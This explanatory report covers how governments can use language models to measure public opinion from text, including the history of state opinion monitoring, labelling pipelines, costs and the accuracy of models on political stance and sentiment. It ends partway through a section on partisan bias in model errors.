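# Governments measuring public opinion with language models and the risk to political accountability

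## What does it mean for a government to measure public opinion with a language model?

To find out what citizens think, a government can poll them or read what they have written. A pollster puts the same question to a sample of people, perhaps a thousand, chosen to resemble the whole country. Reading letters to ministers, replies to official notices and posts on social media was slow until recently, because a person had to do it. A language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, can do most of that work. An official can give it a hundred thousand comments and ask, in ordinary words, how many support a bill and why.

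John F. Kennedy's White House tracked public opinion by hand, through letters and published polls. Kennedy read every fiftieth letter of the thirty thousand that came in, along with a statistical summary of the batch, according to a memoir quoted in *The Presidents and the Polls* (Sudman, 1982). He didn't fully trust either source. At a 1962 press conference, he said he had received 28 letters the previous week about Laos, then the site of a Cold War crisis, and 440 about the tax exemption of a "mercy" foundation. He also questioned the wording of polls. When Gallup found 72 percent against a tax cut that would deepen the debt, Kennedy replied that people might have answered differently if the question had described a tax cut needed to prevent a recession.

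A pollster chooses both the people and the question, so careless wording can distort the results even when the sample is well chosen. Letter writers decide for themselves whether to write and what to write about. They often raise points that no pollster would have thought to ask about, but nobody can work out from 440 letters how many Americans cared about the foundation.

Public opinion is the distribution of views on a question across a whole population, including people who never voice theirs. Expressed opinion is what people put into words where a government can read it. Polls are meant to estimate public opinion, but a language model that analyses text can measure only expressed opinion. The two can differ because most people never write to a minister, organised campaigns write a great deal, and some people write things they don't believe.

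### Sentiment, stance and theme

Suppose a parliament has just voted down a cap on heating prices and somebody posts, "Great work, Parliament. I was so looking forward to another winter indoors in my coat." A government could attach several conflicting labels to this post.

| Label | What it records | Value for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from the wording alone | Whether the tone is positive, negative or neutral | Positive |
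| Sentiment, with the sarcasm understood | The same | Negative |
| Stance on the price cap | Whether the author is for or against a named target | For |
| Stance on Parliament's vote | The same, with a different target | Against |
| Theme | A recurring point that many texts share | Cold homes |

Even if a program detects the sarcasm and correctly labels the tone negative, an official who takes a negative tone for opposition to the cap will still count a supporter as an opponent. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) avoids this problem by defining stance detection as determining from a text whether its author is for, against or neutral towards a particular target, such as a person, organisation or policy.

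Researchers have not always distinguished sentiment, the tone of a text, from stance, the author's position on an issue. Bestvater and Monroe argue in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that sentiment scores became a standard tool for political text even though the people using them often wanted to measure stance. Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *What you say and how you say it*, also want researchers to measure the two separately, since an author can write in a negative tone and still favour a policy. A government needs the distinction because a fall in "sentiment on the housing bill" on its dashboard might come from people who hate the bill or from people who are furious that it hasn't passed yet.

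Themes, by contrast, show which arguments people are making, and a single text can contain several. An official might learn that 3,000 replies mention cold homes and 400 mention the cost to the treasury, without learning how many of the writers want the cap.

### Three kinds of input

Citizens send some text to governments directly, through letters, petitions and responses to consultations. Consultations are the most formal route: a government invites the public to comment on a proposal. People who write in these ways know who will read their words and usually want to have an effect. Campaign groups can also give their members a letter to copy.

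Governments also read text that people write for each other. The EU's asylum agency (EASO), for example, followed migrants' social media posts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined this practice in its *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* (2019). It observed that migrants were using social media to keep in touch with family and swap practical information. Much of what they shared was meant to help others travel, while the agency's reports helped authorities control that travel. The EDPS also warned that the monitoring could discourage people from speaking freely. Posts may well be more candid than consultation replies, but probably only while the people writing them don't expect an official to read them.

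The third kind of input comes from simulated respondents instead of citizens. Researchers tell a language model to answer as a given kind of person would, a practice they call "silicon sampling". *Tastes without distinction* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researchers start from a real survey, instruct the model to adopt a persona built from one respondent's characteristics, and ask it the survey's questions, repeating this several times for each respondent. Using three models, they collected 554,940 synthetic responses, which they could compare with the human respondents' answers.

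Results so far are mixed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces optimism about the method to work by Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced aggregate patterns in US political surveys by giving a model demographic details. Later researchers found that simulated answers can misrepresent the variation within and between groups, and shift with the order and labelling of the answer options. Evidence also seems much scarcer for some countries than for the United States. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) could identify only one earlier study devoted to public opinion in Singapore.

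Simulated answers are predictions of what people would say, not opinions that anyone has expressed. A ministry might reasonably use them to test a draft questionnaire, a use that *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) investigates. If the ministry presented them as public opinion, it would be reporting a guess about citizens it had never contacted.

### Counting posts and watching people

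Aggregate monitoring means reading many texts to produce totals and trends, without recording who wrote what. Individual monitoring means reading texts to identify, profile or act on the people who wrote them. The same software can do both because the early steps are identical. To report that 62 percent of posts oppose a bill, a program first has to label every post, and every social media post comes with an account name. The operator needs only the labels to calculate the percentage, but if the names are kept, sorting them by label produces a list of the bill's opponents.

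The asylum agency's case shows that names can be exposed as soon as posts are read, even when people do the reading. Staff of the European Asylum Support Office (EASO) looked through posts by hand from 2017. EASO's (2019) record of the activity said that the resulting reports covered "changes in sentiment" among groups such as potential asylum seekers and contained no personal data. Staff would clear their browser history every week. But the record also lists what they viewed: names, usernames, locations and sometimes age and nationality, next to people's opinions on migration routes. One sample report described Arabic speakers discussing "a European version of Islam", from which the EDPS inferred that the agency must have processed data about religious beliefs. The EDPS found that the agency had no legal basis for the work and imposed a temporary ban on 30 September 2019.

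Intelligence agencies have also distinguished between measuring broad trends and watching individuals. In 2012 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed its American partners a pilot program called Squeaky Dolphin, which tracked YouTube views, Facebook "likes" and blog visits in real time. BBC's *Snowden leaks* describes a graph of how many Londoners had "liked" links about Liam Fox, a former defence secretary. The speaker's note in the leaked slides, which NBC News (2014) published, reads "Not interested in individuals just broad trends!" But a later slide in NBC News' *Psychology A New Kind of SIGDEV* (2014) states that passive collection gives scale without context, and lists "targeted enrichment" as the solution. The slides don't explain that phrase, but it seems to mean moving from trends back to particular people. The BBC also reported NBC's suggestion that GCHQ could have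 identified users if it had access to such data.

Sentiment analysis works on one person as easily as on a crowd. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026), US immigration enforcement reportedly bought a tool called Tangles in September 2025 that can run this analysis on a single target's posts and add the account to a watch list.

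### Responsiveness and accountability

Knowing what citizens want could make a government more responsive, meaning more likely to do what they want. Political scientists distinguish this from accountability, which is citizens' ability to do something about it when the government doesn't.

Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, call a government responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens have signalled they prefer. These signals can be votes, polls, demonstrations or letter campaigns, and social media posts would also fit. They call a government accountable if citizens can tell whether it is acting in their interest and can keep it in office or remove it based on the results. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, puts more weight on what happens before any such sanction. Officials must explain and justify their conduct to a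 forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

Local governments in China respond to some citizen demands despite having little accountability to citizens. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) ran an online field experiment across 2,103 counties and found that about a third of county governments responded to demands that citizens expressed online. Pan and Xu point out in *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* that these governments responded without any pressure from electoral competition. A reply is a modest form of responsiveness, well short of a change in policy.

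Lyndon Johnson, by contrast, was unresponsive to public opinion on taxes, but voters could still have removed him. He pressed for a tax increase from 1966 to 1968, although a Gallup poll as late as January 1968 found 79 percent of Americans opposed. He eventually chose not to seek re-election. Sudman attributes that decision to private polls and early primaries, at a time when support for the Vietnam War was falling.

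A language model that reads citizens' text helps a government learn what they want, but it doesn't oblige a minister to explain a decision or make the minister easier to remove. Bovens makes the same distinction about consultation in general, which feeds views into policy beforehand but lacks the elements of justification, judgement and consequences. Rulers can also act on what people want without elections. Manin and colleagues note that even dictators can do so if they know what people want and choose to act on it. Egorov and Sonin (2024) argue in *Authoritarian Institutions* that even the most absolute rulers need to follow their subjects' changing needs to stay in power, yet almost always end up badly informed, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

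In a democracy, elections give rulers information about public opinion and let citizens punish rulers. A government that can measure opinion cheaply and constantly with a language model has another source of that information. It might use this information to serve citizens better between elections, or to manage them so that they are less likely to vote it out.

### How states read the public before language models

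States collected public opinion in secret for decades before they had software to help. In 1940 the British Ministry of Information compiled daily reports on morale from regional officers, surveys, postal censorship and other sources. Its *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 26 July, marked "SECRET", records that fewer than 10 percent of employees at one large aircraft factory had heard of the Silent Column, an official campaign against careless talk. The report adds that prosecutions for defeatist talk were widely discussed, which probably made people with defeatist views harder to survey. A day later the Ministry recorded that a newspaper campaign had badly disrupted the work of its morale unit.

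The Nazi state ran a similar operation without a free press to disrupt it. In *Basic Questions Regarding the Mood and Attitude of the German People* (November 1943), the SS Security Service told the party leadership that trust in press and radio had fallen sharply, that people were turning to neutral and enemy news, and that some workers were again talking of classes that "exploit" them. According to Peukert's *Contradictions in the mood of the 'little man'* (1989), such reports stayed secret and went only to selected leaders, while in public the regime portrayed a harmonious national community. The Security Service report also called faith in Hitler "virtually unshaken". Some of that faith was surely sincere, but a reader can't tell how much of it was what people thought safe to say, or what informants thought safe to write down.

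Elected leaders turned to private polls. In April 1935 the Democratic Party feared that Senator Huey Long would split Franklin Roosevelt's vote, and its pollster, Emil Hurja, mailed out 150,000 sample ballots in the name of a magazine that did not exist. About 31,000 came back, according to The Conversation's *The secret origins of presidential polling*, and from them Hurja estimated support at 49 percent for Roosevelt, 43 percent for an unnamed Republican and 7 percent for Long. The estimate suffered from selection bias, the error that arises when the people counted differ from those left out. Hurja had taken names partly from telephone listings, when only the richest 40 percent of Americans had a telephone, and then disregarded the ballots from people on poor relief, who strongly favoured Roosevelt. Sudman writes that by 1940 Roosevelt was asking for the same questions on aid to Britain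 to be repeated at regular intervals so that he could follow the trend.

Social media led governments to measure opinion by reading text again, at first by searching for keywords. In January 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, obtained 285 pages of records through a lawsuit against the Department of Homeland Security. The department was paying the contractor General Dynamics to monitor news and social media, in part to "capture public reaction to major government proposals". One summary covered residents' opposition to moving Guantanamo detainees to a prison in Standish, Michigan. The department later testified to Congress that it did not monitor public reaction to government proposals, but EPIC said the records contradicted this.

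EPIC's *DHS Reveals More Information on Covert Social Media Monitoring Program* (2013) reports that the department's search terms included "cops", "airport" and "zombie". A keyword search can find every post that contains "cops", but somebody still has to read the posts to learn whether each writer wants more police, wants fewer, or is discussing a television drama. With a language model, an official can instead ask a question, such as whether each writer wants the detainees moved to Standish, and get a stance for every post.

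## How does a mass of text become a figure for public opinion, and what does it cost?

Before a dashboard can show that 62 percent of posts oppose a bill, somebody has to collect the posts, throw some out, sort them by language, write instructions for a model, run it, check some of its labels by hand and count the labels. Each step involves a choice, and most of them affect the percentage.

Take a government that proposes a cap on heating prices and wants to know what share of posts support it. Here are five invented ones:

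- **A:** "Cap heating prices now. My mum wears her coat indoors."
- **B:** The same words as A, from another account.
- **C:** "El tope a la calefacción lo pagaremos todos con impuestos." (Spanish: "We will all pay for the heating cap through taxes.")
- **D:** "This heating cap is far too timid. Halve it or don't bother."
- **E:** "A heating price cap means shortages by February."

### Collecting and cleaning the text

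Collection usually starts with a search query. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gathered 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election from X by searching for original posts that contained both "election" and "2024". That search would miss a post that said only "voting on Tuesday, can't wait". In this example, a search for "heating" and "cap" finds A, B, D and E but misses C, so the analysts add Spanish search terms and get all five.

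Next, the analysts look for duplicates. B might come from a bot, or from a person who agreed with A and saw no need to rephrase it. Wang and colleagues deleted duplicates. The UK government's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*, on disability benefits, instead has a separate section for responses to third-party campaigns. The analysts in this example delete B, which leaves one fewer post in support of the cap.

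They also remove irrelevant or unusable items. Wang and colleagues dropped posts of fewer than five words because these are hard to label and often contain little more than a link. This rule seems sensible, but it would also remove "Scrap the cap". A campaign with a short slogan would therefore lose more posts than one with a long slogan. A, C, D and E are all long enough to keep.

A program then detects each post's language, and the analysts decide whether to discard foreign-language posts, translate them or have the model read the originals. Discarding them is easiest, but it can exclude a whole community's views. Keeping them also carries a risk, because, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) notes, the quality of models' labels can fall on text that isn't in English. The analysts keep C.

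### Fixed categories or generated themes

With fixed categories, analysts choose the labels before the model processes any text. In *SentimentPulse*, León-Paredes, Villa-Quishpi and colleagues (2026) built such a system to monitor four social media platforms. They instruct the model to label approval or pride as positive, anger or mockery as negative, and plain information as neutral. The system files a post under "Error" if the model returns anything else. Fixed categories make results easy to compare from week to week, but they can't reveal an argument that nobody anticipated. If the only labels are "for" and "against", the results won't show D's complaint that the cap is too weak.

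The alternative is to have the model draw up a list of themes first and then map each text to it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool for consultations that works this way. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the model goes through the following steps:

1. It expands the consultation question with background from the policy documents.
2. It labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. (DSIT calls this sentiment analysis, although it measures stance.)
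3. It reads the replies in batches, grouped by that label, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges the lists and removes overlaps.
5. It rewords the themes neutrally, so that they don't imply agreement or disagreement.
6. It goes back through every reply and attaches as many of the themes as apply, possibly none, with a reason for each choice.

One reply can carry several themes, so the percentages needn't add up to 100. The merging in step 4 also affects which theme ranks first. If the model keeps "cost to taxpayers" and "shortages" apart, each has one post (C and E), but if it merges them into "economic drawbacks", the new theme covers half of the four posts. Officials can edit the themes, so they are partly responsible for such decisions.

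### Writing the instructions

Whichever design they choose, the analysts have to tell the model what each label means. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, asked models to sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. The models often filed abortion bills under health, but the researchers' codebook puts them under civil rights, so the researchers added a note explaining the rule. Either choice is defensible, but a ministry that used the models' default would see more activity on health and less on civil rights. Adding a little context to the instructions brought the largest gain in accuracy, and adding more sometimes reduced accuracy.

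Changes that look purely technical can also affect how a model labels text. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT labelled 34 percent more content as neutral when they asked it to explain its answers.

This flexibility makes it easy for analysts to get the result they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. By choosing a model and a paraphrase of the instructions, an analyst could produce a statistically significant difference in 94.4 percent of the comparisons where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, the analyst could reverse its direction in 68.3 percent of cases. Prompt choices explained less than 1 percent of the variation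 in how often conclusions went wrong by accident, so trying many setups and keeping the convenient one seems more dangerous than any single wording.

For the heating cap, the analysts write: "Label a post 'for' if its author wants heating prices capped, even at a different level." D counts as support under this rule.

### Labelling and majority voting

The model now labels every post, and the choice of model affects the total. When Wang and colleagues gave six models identical instructions for labelling their election posts, the share labelled as speculation ranged from 32.8 to 58.6 percent.

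To depend less on any one model, analysts can run several and use the label that most of them choose. If three models were each right about 85 percent of posts and erred independently, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time, but real models don't err independently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared 13 models with three human coders on texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed far more on texts that also divided the humans. Voting is therefore likely to help least on the posts that are hardest to label. Wang and colleagues found that a vote among three models generally agreed better with human coders than a single model did, but adding two more models didn't improve agreement further.

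Analysts can also run one model repeatedly and see how often it gives the same answer. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that labels were correct 81 percent of the time when more than 90 percent of the runs agreed, and 68 percent when half or fewer did. Analysts can also have another model settle disagreements. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) points out that an adjudicating model rereads the text and can propose a new answer, whereas a vote can only pick or recombine existing ones.

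In the example, all three models classify A as for the cap and C and E as against it. Two of them classify D as for the cap and one does not, so D counts as "for". The final total will not show this split.

### Checking a sample by hand

People then label some of the posts, and the analysts compare those labels with the models'. Wang and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 posts, about 1 percent of the collection, with three workers on each post. A random sample like this shows how often people and models disagree overall, but most of its posts will be easy to label. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample and then giving people the posts on which models disagree, since these are most likely to expose vague instructions. When they clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among their human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0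 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that people shown a model's label tend to defer to it, so its procedure shows reviewers two conflicting answers instead. A reviewer who saw both "for" and "against" next to D would probably notice that the author wants a cap but rejects this one.

### Adding up and reporting

Two of the four remaining posts are for the cap, so the dashboard shows 50 percent support. Here is what it would have shown if the analysts had made one choice differently:

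| Change | Posts for the cap | Support |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and D, out of four | 50% |
| Keep the duplicate | A, B and D, out of five | 60% |
| Discard posts that aren't in English | A and D, out of three | 67% |
| Count a post as "for" only if its author backs the cap as proposed | A, out of four | 25% |

The last change alters one instruction and halves measured support, although nobody has changed their mind. Each post has an outsized effect when there are only five, but the problem remains with a hundred thousand. If a fifth of those came from people who want a stronger cap, the same change would reclassify all 20,000 of their posts.

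Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. The lower end is the share of all posts that are clearly for the cap. The upper end also counts every ambiguous post as support. If D is the only ambiguous post, the range runs from 1/4 to 2/4, or 25 to 50 percent. A minister may find a range this wide unhelpful, but these posts don't justify a narrower one.

The analysts must also decide what to count. In one case study, León-Paredes and colleagues labelled 49.0 percent of items positive, 36.6 percent negative and 14.2 percent neutral. Excluding the neutral items would raise the positive share to 57 percent, turning a plurality into a majority. Counting posts rather than people also gives prolific authors more weight. The election posts that Wang and colleagues collected, for example, came from only 58,824 users.

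A dashboard usually turns these totals into charts, and some systems add prose. León-Paredes and colleagues built one that selects representative posts and writes a summary for executives, who may remember a vivid example better than the percentage. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that commercial models may change silently while older versions become unavailable, so a sudden drop in support on a trend line might come from a software update. Analysts could test for this by regularly relabelling the same set of old posts.

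### What it costs to label a million posts

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. The election posts averaged 32 words, or about 50 tokens. If the analysts send each post separately with 300 tokens of instructions, and the model answers in 10 tokens, a million posts require 350 million tokens of input and 10 million of output.

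Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for tasks such as classification. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. At the top of the range, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Setup | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 350 × $0.10 + 10 × $0.50 | $40 |
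| Cheap model, batch processing at half price | $40 ÷ 2 | $20 |
| Cheap model that adds a 60-token reason | 350 × $0.10 + 70 × $0.50 | $70 |
| Vote among three models at the cheap price | 3 × $40 | $120 |
| Top model | 350 × $8 + 10 × $40 | $3,200 |

These figures depend on the assumptions. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost would rise from $40 to $290. If the analysts instead put a hundred posts in each request, so that the posts shared one set of instructions, it would fall to about $10. Batching the posts needn't make the labels worse. Gunes and colleagues found that some larger batch was more accurate than one text at a time in more than half of their setups, although accuracy dropped when they sent a thousand at once.

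In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by roughly 80 percent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On the same assumptions, the job would have cost about $410 before the cut and $82 after it.

Human coders cost far more. The crowd workers whom Wang and colleagues hired took 28 seconds per post at $15 an hour. They gave each post five yes-or-no labels, so a single stance label might take less time. At their rate, a million posts would take one person 7,778 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and cost about $117,000. Consultation replies take longer still. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)* estimates that 30,000 of them take about 25 analysts three months.

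A comparison with polling is rougher, because prices vary widely with the method and pollsters seldom publish them. Assuming a national poll costs $50,000, a government could use the same money to label a million posts a day with the cheap model for 1,250 days, or more than three years. It would still not have a representative sample, which is much of what a pollster charges for.

### What has not become cheap

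A government already holds the replies to its own consultations, but it may have to buy social media posts. X had discontinued its access scheme for academics, and the basic subscription that Wang and colleagues used let them collect 10,000 posts a month, later 15,000. At the higher limit, collecting a million posts would take about five and a half years. X reserves its full archive for enterprise customers. Scraping avoids the subscription but takes time. In the second case study by León-Paredes and colleagues, scraping took up most of the running time, while the model labelled 12 items a second, or about a million a day.

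People must still be paid to check the labels by hand. If three people each check 1 percent of a million posts at the crowd workers' speed and wage, the work takes 233 hours and costs $3,500, nearly ninety times the price of the labelling. Some checks are much larger. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. A ministry that wants to save money can save little more on labelling, so it will be tempted to cut the checking.

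## How accurately do language models label political text?

Analysts check a model's labels by hand by having a person label the same posts, then scoring how well the two sets of labels match. The choice of score matters because a model can be wrong in more than one way.

### Precision, recall and the F1 score

Suppose somebody replies to a consultation on the heating cap and mentions cold homes, the cost to taxpayers and shortages. A person labels the reply with all three themes, and researchers treat these reference labels as correct. The model labels it with only cold homes and the cost to taxpayers.

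Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right. Both are, so precision is 2/2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found, which is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If the model had attached every theme on a list of 30, its recall would be 1 but its precision only 0.1. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, while F1 would be 0.18.

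Separate figures for precision and recall are often useful too. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built on politicians' social media posts, compares how well eight small models identify controversial ones. When Gemma-3-1B flagged a post, it was right 82 percent of the time (precision), but it found only 24 percent of the controversial posts (recall). Counting the posts it flagged would therefore give less than a third of the true number.

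Accuracy, the share of correct labels, can mislead when one label is rare. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine models on finding populist rhetoric in Italian party manifestos. The best one labelled 90 percent of the sentences correctly, yet its F1 score was 0.46. These figures imply that at most 14 percent of the sentences were populist, so a program that labelled every sentence non-populist would have been right at least 86 percent of the time.

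With three labels, such as for, against and neutral, researchers often calculate F1 for each label and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. Others use weighted F1, which weights the average by how common each label is. In *Analyzing public sentiment in Iranian presidential elections on Twitter*, Askarizade and Davoodijam chose DeepSeek-V3 to label 111,386 Persian tweets because it had the highest weighted F1 on 500 hand-labelled ones. They took this as a sign that it did well on the most common labels, but weighted F1 doesn't show how well it did on the rest.

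### When human coders disagree

All of these scores assume that the reference labels are correct. For political text, people often can't agree on what the correct label is.

In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (Khare, Shin and Singhal, 2026), two coders labeled the same 250 comments. They chose the same sentiment for 73 percent of the comments, the same stance towards India for 72 percent and the same stance towards Pakistan for 78 percent. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for matches expected by chance, were between 0.54 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

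Disagreement between the two coders limits how closely any model can match both. A model that copied the first coder's sentiment labels exactly would match the second coder's on only 73 percent of comments. No set of labels could average more than 87 percent agreement with the two coders, because it could match at most one of them on the other 27 percent of comments.

The way researchers settle disputed labels affects a model's score. Khare and colleagues let three models vote on the disputed sentiment and stance labels. One of them was GPT-5.2, which then scored a kappa of 0.66 to 0.78 against the reference it had helped to create. It scored 0.80 to 0.83 on the comments where both coders had agreed from the start, but those were easier to label. An unrelated paper also called *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports that a model's stance labels for Reddit comments on the war in Gaza matched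 a person's 87 percent of the time. The researchers warn that this figure measures consistency with a single rater.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on who the coders are. GPT-5.2 agreed more with the coder who relied on translations for Hindi and Urdu (0.65 to 0.74) than with the one who could read both languages (0.54 to 0.60). Few of the comments contained Hindi or Urdu, so Khare and colleagues suspect that the model and the first coder both lacked regional context. If so, a ministry that hires outsiders to check a model's labels might overestimate its accuracy, because the checkers miss the same things as the model.

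### Scores for sentiment and stance

Hilbig's May 2026 benchmark covers 34 political science tasks, most with 500 texts. Seven of the tasks concern position or tone, and the table shows the best result any of the nine models achieved on each.

| Text and question | Possible labels | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: stance on Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court justice | 2 | GPT-5.5 | 0.95 |
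| Tweets: stance on the Women's March | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 |
| Political statements: stance on Donald Trump | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Tweets: stance on five political targets | 3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.77 |
| US political adverts: tone towards a candidate | 3 | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.71 |
| Tweets: sentiment about Supreme Court rulings | 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.67 |
| Tweets: stance on content moderation | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 |

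The two tasks with the highest scores had only two labels, so the models never had to recognise a neutral text. Hilbig also calculated F1 differently for these tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the other five. The lowest score is for content moderation, the task that most resembles a question about government policy. One task isn't enough to prove that texts about policies are harder to label than texts about people, but a ministry shouldn't assume that models will score as well on a housing bill as they did on Kavanaugh.

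Accuracy depended much more on the task than on the model. Averaged over all 34 tasks, the top four models were within about 0.02 of each other, and the cheap GPT-5.4 nano trailed GPT-5.5 by only 0.03. One of the top four, Gemma 4 31B, ran on a laptop, so a government could keep citizens' text on its own computers without losing much accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models that may do better, but even the best available model probably won't make the hard tasks easy.

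Models could also be less accurate in real use than on the benchmark. Several of the datasets are public, and Hilbig can't rule out that the models were trained on them. Models couldn't have been trained on labelled examples about a newly announced bill, because none would have been published yet.

Models have done worse on text about public health rules. Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues, in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, tested ChatGPT-4 and four other tools on 400 Australian news items and 400 tweets about measures such as masks and vaccination. Two people agreed fairly well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.69 for the news and 0.75 for the tweets. The kappa between each tool and the human labels was below 0.5. ChatGPT-4 gave the same label to 55 percent of the tweets that people labelled positive.

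Part of that gap may come from confusing sentiment with stance. The human coders recorded the attitude to the health measure, so an angry tweet attacking opponents of vaccines counted as positive. A tool that scores tone would label it negative. Hutchinson and colleagues published in April 2026 but used a version of ChatGPT from March 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. They had chosen tools that public health analysts could easily access, though, and an analyst today could still ask a much better model to rate a tweet's tone when they need its stance.

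### Neutral posts and sarcasm

Language models often mislabel neutral posts. In *Large Language Models’ Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 on posts about HPV vaccination and heated tobacco. Accuracy ranged from 68 to 98 percent on 1,600 posts that took a side, and from 31 to 79 percent on 400 neutral posts. When the models mislabelled a post that took a side, they usually called it neutral. A dashboard that relies on these labels may therefore overstate or understate the share of neutral posts.

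The evidence that language models struggle with sarcasm is thinner than the problem's reputation suggests. Hu, Modi and Szymanski (2025), in *Using LLMs to Infer Non-Binary COVID-19 Sentiments of Chinese Micro-bloggers*, used Llama 3 8B, a small model, to sort posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. It scored an F1 of 0.43 on sarcastic posts and about 0.8 on positive, negative and neutral ones. However, only seven of the 199 test posts were sarcastic, and the model caught three of them. The reference labels also came from another model, although a native speaker checked them.

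*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports better results from a larger test of three small open models on 500 tweets, some of them ironic. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Stronger models may well do better, but they would find it harder to label a joke that depends on knowing the author, such as praise for a minister from an account that attacks the minister every day.

Coded language is hard to label for a similar reason. People who use it want only some readers to understand it. Hu and colleagues counted sarcasm separately because Weibo users may use it to get criticism past moderators, and they cite earlier research on users who evaded censorship with memes. A test set may also understate how often models miss coded language, because the people who labeled the texts can miss it too.

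More context can help a model label such posts accurately. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on political bias in Bangla news, cites work by Sucu and colleagues, who improved stance accuracy in a political forum by 17.5 to 38.5 percent by giving the model information about the user. *Whose Side Are You On?*, the Gaza paper, likewise suggests that user history could reduce ambiguity. But a government that did this would have to keep a record of what each person had written, so it would be monitoring individuals to improve its monitoring of the public as a whole.

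### Languages and platforms

Results are mixed on whether models make more errors in languages that have much less training text than English, though one would expect them to.

*Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel, 2025) tested five models from 2023 on 16,787 South African tweets about ten areas of government, including policing and sanitation. GPT-4 mislabeled the sentiment of 8.6 percent of the English tweets, 7.0 percent of the Sepedi tweets and 7.3 percent of the Setswana tweets. A majority vote among the five models was wrong 0.5 percent of the time.

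These tweets may have been unusually clear. The annotators disagreed on 0.6 percent of a subset of 1,000, far less than the coders of the India–Pakistan comments. The majority vote was also surprisingly accurate. The five models were wrong about 11 percent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, three or more would have been wrong on about 1 percent of tweets. Models often make the same mistakes, so other governments shouldn't expect voting to work this well.

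Mabokela and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT and similar models did significantly worse in African languages. *Read Between the Lines* raises the concern that models may favour certain political viewpoints, especially in languages such as Bangla. A government with several official languages would need a separate hand-labelled sample in each. Otherwise it could mistake a difference in the model's accuracy for a difference in opinion between communities.

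The same thing can happen between platforms. On Facebook, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 93 percent of posts against HPV vaccination and 84 percent of posts in favour. On Twitter, it recognised 83 percent of posts against and 90 percent of posts in favour. If opinion were evenly split on both platforms and the model labelled every post it missed as neutral, 53 percent of the posts it counted as taking a side would be against vaccination on Facebook, compared with 48 percent on Twitter. A health ministry would see a majority against the vaccine on Facebook and a majority for it on Twitter, even though opinion was the same on both. Kim and colleagues suggest that the length and wording of posts may explain the reversal, but they didn't test this.

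### Do the errors favour one political side?

They can, though the research so far doesn't show a consistent lean to the left or the right.

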